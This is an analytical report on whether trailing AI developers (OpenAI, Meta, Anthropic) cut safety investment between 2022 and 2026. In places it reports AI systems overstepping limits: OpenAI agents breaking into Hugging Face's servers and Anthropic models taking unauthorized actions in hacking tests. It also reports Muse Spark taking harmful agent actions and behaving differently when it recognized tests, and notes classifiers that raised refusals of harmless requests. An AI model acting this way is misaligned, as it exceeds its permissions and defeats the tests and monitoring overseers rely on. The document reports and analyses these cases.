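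On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. That month, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

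OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18 and confirmed two separate measures, which news of "a paused training run" can easily conflate. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, with no set start date, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

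OpenAI also gave an unusually concrete figure for safety investment. Its new monitoring software added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. That percentage is relative to the monitored work, not the company's whole computing budget, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI has kept its 20% pledge.

The amount of research OpenAI gave up is harder to determine. The company wrote of great cost and delays, and many experiments with Astra were still on hold in mid-August. Yet Fortune reported that experiments per researcher reached their highest level that month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Both accounts can be true if AI agents ran many small experiments while the largest ones were on hold.

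OpenAI was behind Anthropic in capability and revenue when it paused, so the case is a clear exception to the idea that a trailing company always cuts safety. It is less clear that the pause was voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own policy committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and that it had never before paused development over safety. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers weeks earlier, so it needed to fix its security anyway, though it told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. Outside pressure was also rising. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) also described recent incidents involving models from Anthropic and Meta, and efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

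OpenAI may also have felt less far behind than it looked, because its executives had seen Astra's results. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company said at Astra's release that the model surpassed Anthropic's best, though OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra* announcement included an overall index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2. Still, a company that expects to regain the lead within weeks can accept a two-week pause more easily than one with nothing ready.

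Despite the pause, OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, 27 days after warning that the model might be Critical. By then it had confirmed the rating. It started with a limited set of organizations and blocked advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but how long they lasted is not known. OpenAI was still promising to arrange outside testing of Astra's abilities when it issued the warning. Unless some of that work had begun earlier without announcement, outside testers had no more time with OpenAI's first Critical model than METR had with GPT-5. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the company released the model while still working on the problem.

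Later that month OpenAI withdrew another planned release, GPT-6.1, because of security concerns, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was strengthening its defenses to resume frontier training, including by cutting training environments off from the internet. The safety report for one GPT-6.1 model, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came out on October 26. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 22 days later. At that pace, the 20 business days of testing that the European code recommends no longer fit between releases, so testers have to start on a new model before the company has released the previous one.

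## Meta's responsible-AI reorganizations, 2022–2026

Since 2023, OpenAI and Google have each been ahead at some times and behind at others, but Meta has trailed throughout. Its record at first appears to support the idea that companies do less on safety when they trail. Between September 2022 and October 2025, Meta broke up two teams that looked for harm in its products, began automating most of its product risk reviews and dismissed more than 100 people who worked on risk and compliance.

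Dismissals, transfers and automation affect safety work differently, though news reports tend to call them all cuts. When Meta dismisses a reviewer, it has one fewer. When it moves a reviewer to a product team, that person may do the same job closer to the engineers, or may be assigned to build a chatbot instead. When software takes over a review, fewer people look at each product, but the company may check more products, and more consistently.

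| Date | Change | People affected | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Responsible Innovation team ends | About two dozen | Most moved, the rest had no guarantee of a job |
| By October 2023 | Responsible AI team shrinks | From nearly 40 to about 25 | Some dismissed |
| November 2023 | Responsible AI team splits up | About 25 | Moved to product and infrastructure teams |
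| Spring 2025 | Software takes over many risk reviews | Unknown | Reviewers kept the new and complex cases |
| May 2025 | Generative AI group splits in two | Unknown | Moved, with no job cuts |
| October 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs shrinks | About 600 | Dismissed |
| October 2025 | Risk and compliance teams shrink | More than 100 | Dismissed as automated processes replaced manual ones |

### Savings before ChatGPT

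Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to identify ways new products and updates could harm society. Its engineers and ethics experts consulted users, academics and privacy specialists. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that Meta disbanded the team in September 2022. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of the members.

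Meta's finances explain this decision better than a race to build chatbots does. In July the company had reported its first fall in revenue since going public a decade earlier. Its shares had lost more than half their value since January, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that teams would shrink. Meta cut 11,000 employees that year, around 13% of its workforce, according to ITPro's *Meta layoffs hit staff at WhatsApp, Instagram, and Reality Labs divisions*. A chatbot race can't explain the decision because ChatGPT came out almost three months later, and OpenAI reportedly launched it at short notice, so Meta could not have heard about it in advance.

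Competition can also lead a company to cut costs, however, because it can lower the profits that fund safety work, as in Tsoy's model. TikTok was competing with Meta for users and advertisers in 2022 and may have caused part of the fall in Meta's revenue. If so, competition in social media helped to end the team, but the claim about frontier developers concerns competition in AI.

Meta also spent so long trying to save money that this could explain almost any cut, so it doesn't tell us much about why a particular safety team was eliminated in a particular month. Zuckerberg called 2023 Meta's "year of efficiency", and Hays (2024), in *Meta’s ‘permanent’ efficiency layoffs affected about 100 employees*, found the company still reorganizing in the name of efficiency in October 2024.

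### Caution after Galactica

Meta had no major chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, partly because it had become more careful. In 2022 it had offered the public two language models, a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, a model for scientific writing. Both produced false statements and drew heavy criticism. Meta took Galactica offline in November, days after launching it and about two weeks before ChatGPT came out. *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation in which more than a dozen current and former employees explained why Meta had fallen behind. One reason was that these failures had made the company cautious, especially after years of public anger about Facebook and Instagram.

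This counts against the laggard claim, since Meta held back even though it was trailing. But the same employees gave several reasons unrelated to caution. Meta was short of advanced chips, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had little enthusiasm for language models. Six of the 14 people who wrote the paper on Llama, its main language model, had left or lost their jobs. Meta may therefore have had little product to hold back. Its caution also seems to have applied mostly to products under its own name, because in February 2023 it released Llama for outside researchers to run themselves.

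Meta's caution also didn't last, and by the middle of 2023 it had announced chatbots for Messenger and WhatsApp. Google's leaders took ChatGPT's popularity as a sign that the public would tolerate mistakes, while Meta had reason to expect the opposite after its experience with Galactica. Each company's caution in those months probably depended on its own recent experience as well as its rank.

### The end of the Responsible AI team

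Meta's Responsible AI team, founded in 2019, worked to prevent harm from the company's AI. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarizes an Insider investigation, gives the founding year as 2020. It reports that the team grew from 30 people to nearly 40, then shrank to about 25 by the autumn of 2023. The team's purpose had also narrowed, and one insider described the new job as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, the former head of Meta's AI group, said this shift toward compliance had begun in 2022, and he found it reasonable. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* repeats another description from Insider, that layoffs had left "a shell of a team".

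The savings program can explain why the team shrank, but perhaps not why it shrank so much. The team lost roughly a third of its members, while Meta as a whole lost 13% of its staff in 2022. Further layoffs in 2023 narrow the difference, and the figure of 25 is an estimate. But if these numbers are about right, the team's share of Meta's workforce fell.

In November 2023 Meta split up what remained of its Responsible AI team. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reports that most members joined the generative AI group Meta had formed that February, and the rest went to a unit that builds the systems AI products run on. A spokesman, Jon Carvill, said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The Decoder quotes him as saying the changes would help Meta "better scale to meet our future needs".

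The move was part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI, where Meta was trying to catch up, so competition is a plausible cause. Outside analysts suggested other causes in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Nikhil Lai of the research firm Forrester saw the move as part of Meta's "year of efficiency". Michael Bennett of Northeastern University thought Meta might expect new laws to make compliance staff more useful than in-house ethicists. Pesenti's account of when Meta shifted to compliance gives Bennett's idea some support, though lawsuits could have had the same effect as future laws.

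### Did moving the staff reduce safety work?

To tell whether the reorganization reduced Meta's safety work, someone would have to follow the 25 or so people involved after November 2023. It would be most useful to know how much of their time still went to safety, whether they could delay a launch, and whether their new managers rewarded them for finding problems or for shipping features. A count of the problems found in each product before release would be even better, because it would measure results and not just effort.

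None of this appears to be public. Carvill's assurance is the main evidence that the work continued, and it came from the company on the day it had to defend the decision. There is a little indirect evidence on each side. Before the split, the team had published more than 20 documents explaining how Facebook's and Instagram's recommendation systems worked, which shows what a separate team could produce. But the team reportedly had little control over its own work, and people who need other departments' agreement for everything may achieve more once they work alongside the engineers.

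Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that he advises companies to put ethics staff in product teams and also keep a separate group to oversee risk and compliance. Meta had other reviewers outside its product teams, so the effect of the 2023 split depended partly on how much those reviewers could still do, and in 2025 Meta changed their job too.

### Risk reviews by software

For years, Meta's staff had reviewed new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for threats to privacy, dangers to children and ways to spread falsehoods, and had to approve each feature before it could reach billions of users. According to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), software would soon make up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" that listed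 the risks and how to address them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. A person would review the project only if it involved new risks or if the team asked for a human review.

Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex questions, and that it audited the software's decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which are hard to call low-risk. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, agreed that automation could streamline the reviews but worried about who would now make the judgments. Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch products, and he said self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises".

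Whether such a system weakens safety work depends heavily on how many reviewers the company keeps. Suppose 50 people review 1,000 projects a year, or 20 each, and software takes over 900, leaving 100 difficult ones. If all 50 people stay, each has only two projects a year and can study them closely. If the company keeps five people, each still has 20, and the difficult projects get no more attention than before.

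Meta dismissed reviewers in October 2025, when it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for products, wrote to staff that an automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results than manual reviews, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas". He offered no figures that outsiders could check. The total number of compliance staff is also unknown, so it is impossible to say whether Meta kept most of its reviewers or only a few.

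Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* finds Protti's explanation plausible. Meta had hired, fired and rehired large numbers of people since 2020 while nearly doubling its revenue, so its older review processes may well have been inefficient. The affected teams also seem to have been responsible for complying with a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, under which Meta paid $5 billion and accepted independent privacy audits every other year until 2039. The settlement limits how far Meta can let its privacy reviews decline but does not protect reviews of other risks.

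Competition probably played some part in the automation. Allyn and Bond say Meta wanted to move faster partly because of growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap. They also point to politics, since Meta had recently ended its fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hate speech while Zuckerberg sought good relations with President Trump. Reviews of false and violent content would have become less important under such a policy even if Meta had had no rivals. Meta's documents suggested that users in the European Union, where the law requires more of online platforms, might see less of the change.

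### After Llama 4

Meta's position worsened visibly in April 2025, when Llama 4 came out about ten months behind the best model. Llama 4's poor reception can't have caused the plan to automate reviews, because Protti had announced the plan to employees in March.

The changes that clearly followed Llama 4 mainly affected the people who build models. In May 2025 Meta split its generative AI group into a product team and a team for models such as Llama. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reports that the aim was to release products faster and that nobody lost a job. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

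In October, Meta laid off about 600 people from the new division, the same week as the cuts in the risk organization. The layoffs affected infrastructure, product roles and FAIR, the company's long-standing research unit, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division*. Meta spared TBD Lab, where many of its expensive new recruits worked. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that about 3,000 people remained, so Meta had cut roughly one in six. Molla links the reorganization to Meta's efforts to improve on Llama 4 in *Meta says it’s replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*.

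These changes show a trailing company reorganizing to catch up, but there is no count of the safety staff among the 600. Two years earlier, Meta had moved its Responsible AI staff into the generative AI group and an infrastructure unit. It then split the generative AI group and cut infrastructure jobs. Some of those 25 people may have lost their jobs in October 2025 without anyone reporting it as a safety cut. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes another round of layoffs across the company in May 2026, which raises the same problem. Newspapers notice when a company closes a safety team, but later losses are almost invisible from outside once the company has spread the team's members among other teams.

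### The Muse models and their safety reports

Meta released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, on April 8, 2026. It still trailed the best models. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent the previous nine months rebuilding how it trained models, so the year's wait was not a safety measure. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta, which had let people download its Llama models, kept Muse Spark on its own servers. This made the model safer in one respect, because Meta could add safeguards later or withdraw it, but a company might also keep a costly model to itself for commercial reasons.

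On the day it released Muse Spark, Meta announced a new version of its safety framework and a new kind of document, the Safety & Preparedness Report, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 20 days later and runs to more than 150 pages. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model probably posed a high risk of helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore trained the model to refuse such requests and added monitoring for persistent misuse, then rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower.

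Meta also published results that made its model look worse than some rivals'. Attackers who could adapt their requests over several turns got forbidden answers from Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether models working as agents would take harmful actions, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then found that this awareness had affected the model's behavior in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities.

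Some of the testing was less independent than Apollo's. Before the release, Meta used PropensityBench, which places models in simulated high-stakes situations. University of Maryland researchers developed the test with Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, and Meta had just invested in Scale AI. Wang, the chief AI officer and the executive with the most to gain from catching up with OpenAI, also helped decide whether the model was safe enough to release. He made the final judgment on risk with the director of alignment and risk, after consulting the legal, policy and compliance teams.

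Even so, a company cutting its safety work as far as it could would be unlikely to produce this report. Meta's safety work in 2026 seems to have shifted toward catastrophic risks, after the 2025 cuts left fewer people to review its apps for more ordinary harms. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect from Trout's argument about customers, since users notice a leak of private data more readily than a well-run test for biological weapons. The new European rules for general-purpose AI models may explain part of the shift. The Future of Life Institute noticed the improvement and moved Meta from sixth place to fourth in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

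Meta's later reports vary in timing and scope. In June, Meta ran only part of the original tests on Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer, and concluded that the risk levels had not changed. Meta published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on July 9, the same day it released the model. It introduced Muse Wonder on October 12 (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) and linked to a model card that day. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that the card covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon".

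Meta released Muse Wonder first and left part of the safety evidence for later, which matters more than it did for Muse Spark. In April, Meta had treated Muse Spark's poor results as an agent as a warning for the future, because its Meta AI assistant could not yet act through users' other software. Meta built Muse Wonder for that kind of work, such as preparing insurance claims and handling messages and calendars. Meta also said that with Muse Wonder it had caught up with ChatGPT and Claude, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Google was likewise trying to reach the front when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before part of the safety evidence. Four weeks after Muse Wonder, Meta released a smaller model, Muse Ember, which *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta, 2026) promotes as better value than Anthropic's and OpenAI's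 small models.

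## Anthropic's releases and delays, 2022–2026

Of the four companies, Anthropic has changed its competitive position the most. It had no product in 2022, and by the summer of 2026 it led OpenAI in revenue and, narrowly, in model capability. It has presented itself from the start as the developer that takes safety most seriously. It kept its first model from the public while the company was little known, released models more freely as it gained on its competitors, and began holding them back again in 2026. If trailing made companies careless, Anthropic would instead have cut corners in its early years and become more careful as it caught up.

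| Date | Decision | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Keeps the first Claude model from the public | New entrant with no product |
| March 2023 | Releases Claude | Behind OpenAI |
| March 2024 | Releases Claude 3 | Narrowly first in capability, far behind in revenue |
| May 2025 | Adds stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Behind OpenAI in both |
| April 2026 | Restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Behind OpenAI on the public index, ahead in revenue |
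| June 2026 | Releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone | First in both |
| Summer 2026 | Pauses some training and testing after incidents | First in both |
| November 2026 | Delays its next large training run and some releases | Ahead in revenue, with first place in capability changing hands |

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company explained that it had used the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public because it did not want to speed up progress by demonstrating what the most advanced models could do. OpenAI had the same worry about GPT-4 and called it acceleration risk.

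In hindsight, this may be the most expensive release decision any developer has made for safety, because the first popular chatbot gave OpenAI a lead among consumers that lasted for years. But nobody knew in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI itself expected little from ChatGPT. Anthropic had also just raised $580 million and had no customers, so it lost no existing revenue by waiting. The decision is therefore only moderate evidence against the laggard claim.

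Withholding Claude did not prevent a race, either. OpenAI reportedly rushed ChatGPT out because its executives feared that Anthropic would release a chatbot first. If that is right, Anthropic put pressure on an established company without releasing anything. The new-entrant claim can then hold even when the entrant is more careful than the established company.

Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. It said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would do less to speed up the field. OpenAI had given a similar reason for publishing a larger version of GPT-2 in May 2019, and even a company with no interest in winning could have reasoned this way.

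Anthropic did have an interest in winning by then. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. The document was meant to raise money, so it may exaggerate what Anthropic's leaders believed. But if they believed even part of it, they had a strong commercial reason not to withhold another model.

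### Claude 3 and the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks. This upset some close followers of the company, who had understood that Anthropic would stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. According to a LessWrong post by Gwern Branwen, the early investor Dustin Moskovitz recalled Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

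Anthropic had not published such a promise. The closest it came was in 2023, when it said it published little research on improving models' abilities because it did not wish to increase the rate of progress. Whether Claude 3 broke the reported private promise depends on what "meaningfully" means. Claude 3 took first place from GPT-4, which had held it for a year, but it came closer to matching GPT-4 than surpassing it. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's lead over the next company in the following months never exceeded 2.3 points, which was less than the uncertainty in the scores.

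The dispute is relevant to competition because it concerns a type of restraint unrelated to testing. Anthropic published Claude 3's safety results on the day of the release, so there is no sign that it hurried the tests to catch OpenAI. But between 2022 and 2024 it gave up its policy of not showing rivals what was possible. Amodei defended this in October 2026, writing that a company can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier, and that he had learned this "repeatedly". His reason sounds sincere, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to sell the best model, and it is hard to think of a release it would rule out.

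### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements at each level. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model with Level 3 safeguards, according to Contrary Research. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical knowledge make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

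The new standard required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" these abilities and to meet seven criteria, according to the company's report on the safeguards. The main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get past them, ran automated tests, and prepared to respond quickly if someone found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards. The company also made the model harder to steal.

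These measures made Anthropic's models more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that an earlier version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model and made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often. The version Anthropic put into use may have been cheaper, but the company still accepted an added cost on every conversation while OpenAI was ahead in both capability and revenue. This is better evidence against the laggard claim than the 2022 decision, because Anthropic now had paying customers who could leave.

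OpenAI added comparable biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent two months later. Amodei would call this a "race to the top", his term for how a careful company can push others to match it. But OpenAI's framework also called for such safeguards once its models reached a similar level, so it might have added them anyway.

Anthropic did worse at keeping its promises about its own oversight than at maintaining its safeguards. It had set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the trust should have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but that the company's website still listed only four directors. Neglect is a more likely explanation for the empty seat than competition, since filling it would not have delayed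 any model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* describes how Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and weakened its promise to halt work on models that outpaced its safety measures. Two months later, Anthropic held back its most capable model.

Anthropic judged the model, Claude Mythos Preview, so much better at hacking than earlier models that it gave access only to selected organizations, to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploited them. The company called this program Project Glasswing.

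In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that Mythos was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may have been shorter than seven months, because OpenAI may also have been above the trend. In August, four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI warned that its unreleased Astra model might have "Critical" hacking abilities. The two companies used different tests, but Anthropic seems to have led by a few months in this one skill.

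OpenAI was in first place on Epoch AI's general index all that spring. Anthropic was holding back its best model, so it was probably closer to the lead in April than the index showed, and perhaps ahead. If it was ahead, the case supports the view that a company with a lead can wait to release a model. Anthropic could have taken first place sooner by releasing the model to everyone.

On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It had safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model, and it put Anthropic in first place. The wait of about two months gave software makers a head start and gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards, both of which the company had cited as reasons for the restriction. Nothing suggests that a rival's launch forced the date.

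Still, the restriction hurt Anthropic less than it might have. Companies that make or depend on software were glad to get early access, and a developer short of computing power has reason to ration a large model anyway. The announcement was also good publicity. Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Epoch AI's finding that the jump was real weakens this accusation, though an accurate warning can still help sell a product. Around the time it released Fable 5, Anthropic also filed confidentially to go public, which gave it another reason not to wait much longer.

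### Incidents in the summer of 2026

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which its models had taken unauthorized actions during hacking tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and in one case an outside tester had left a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company then stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

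About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work, so the increase in safety staff was temporary. Most of the training had resumed by September 1.

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic was ahead at the time and OpenAI was behind. If rank had governed their behavior, Anthropic should have paused for longer or paused more of its work, but there is no clear sign that it did. A frightening incident seems to have mattered more than rank.

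This also makes the later delays harder to interpret, because a company that has just discovered holes in its own security will probably spend more on fixing them for a while, whatever its rivals are doing.

### The delays of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei published an essay announcing several steps. They affect different stages of the work, though some news reports treated them as a single pause on the next model's release.

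The most prominent delay was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

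Separately, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models it had already trained, delaying some launches, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Amodei did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell how long customers waited. The wait can't have been long for every model, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

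Finally, the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. AI now does a good part of that research, so a better model speeds up work on the next one. Amodei wants to slow this cycle, known as recursive self-improvement, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic also moved staff to alignment and security work. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees indefinitely from the teams that build and run its models, and it was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Revenue per employee was above $6.6 million in September, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's share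 prospectus. That implies a workforce of very roughly 5,000 to 10,000, depending on how the company calculated the revenue figure. The transfers would then be only 1 or 2% of staff, but they came from the teams whose time is most valuable in a race. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computing clusters.

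The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model understates the effect a little. The main reason the effect is so small is presumably that research continues during the delay, and the postponed run can use what the researchers learn.

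| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's rapid improvement | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. They suggest that the 14-day wait will have a larger effect than the pretraining delay, which got more attention, if Anthropic keeps to the wait. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, which leaves the company free to drop it.

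To judge whether competition reduces safety investment, however, we should look at what a delay costs Anthropic rather than how many days it slows the field. A company could give up a great deal of revenue and barely change when dangerous systems arrive, because other companies keep going. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Epoch AI's index supports his view. The models that have led it since GPT-4 stayed first for a median of about seven weeks, so a model released six weeks late could miss most of its time at the top.

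Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors were not worried about the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a rumor that weekend about a breakthrough in code-breaking may also have affected the price, but the shares would probably have fallen if investors had thought the delay ruinous. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, so it lost only the sales the next one would have added.

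### Did Anthropic have a comfortable lead?

Anthropic's lead did not look long enough in November 2026 to survive a delay of some months.

Anthropic's revenue was still growing very fast by ordinary standards, but much more slowly than before. Huxiu's figures put revenue at $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, including $11.56 billion in the second quarter, which was about 144% more than in the first. In the third quarter it rose only 45%, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic had struggled in those months compared with OpenAI. He blamed unpopular versions of its Opus model, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentioned a possible summer dip in demand and expected growth to recover.

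The lead in capability was changing when Anthropic delayed its training run. OpenAI's own comparison in September had put Claude Fable 5.1 slightly ahead of Astra, but OpenAI published the system card for its next model, GPT-6.2, on November 17. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks later. If Anthropic became less careful when a rival closed in, it would have started the run on time.

This is probably the best evidence in Anthropic's record against the shrinking-lead claim, though there are reasons to discount it. OpenAI was slowing down as well. On October 23 it was still strengthening its defenses so that it could resume frontier training, and a delay does less competitive harm when the main rival is delayed too. Anthropic was also extremely rich. It had more than $130 billion on hand before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz, and *Anthropic delays the training of its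 latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the offering on November 19 raised $81 billion. The standard argument is that a lead lets a company be cautious, but money can partly substitute for a lead. Also, only Anthropic knows whether the training run would have been ready to start in November.

Anthropic also faced pressures other than competition. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but the summer's incidents were recent. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Voters angry about AI had just given the Democrats control of the House, and Amodei was asking Congress for a law. Anthropic recruits researchers by its reputation for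 safety, so looking reckless that month might have hurt it more than a six-week delay.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

A month before the delays, Amodei argued publicly and in unusual detail about whether Anthropic was still the company it claimed to be. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticized the company over a leaked draft of an AI bill and gave nine examples of conduct that worried him. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both sides.

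Calvin's first four examples were about scale and speed: a team designing custom chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development work, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up research. He also cited the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and a weaker companion policy that contained nothing binding on models used inside the company. His political examples began with a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, saying that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic had also proposed a federal law that would override significant parts of state law, and had commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September.

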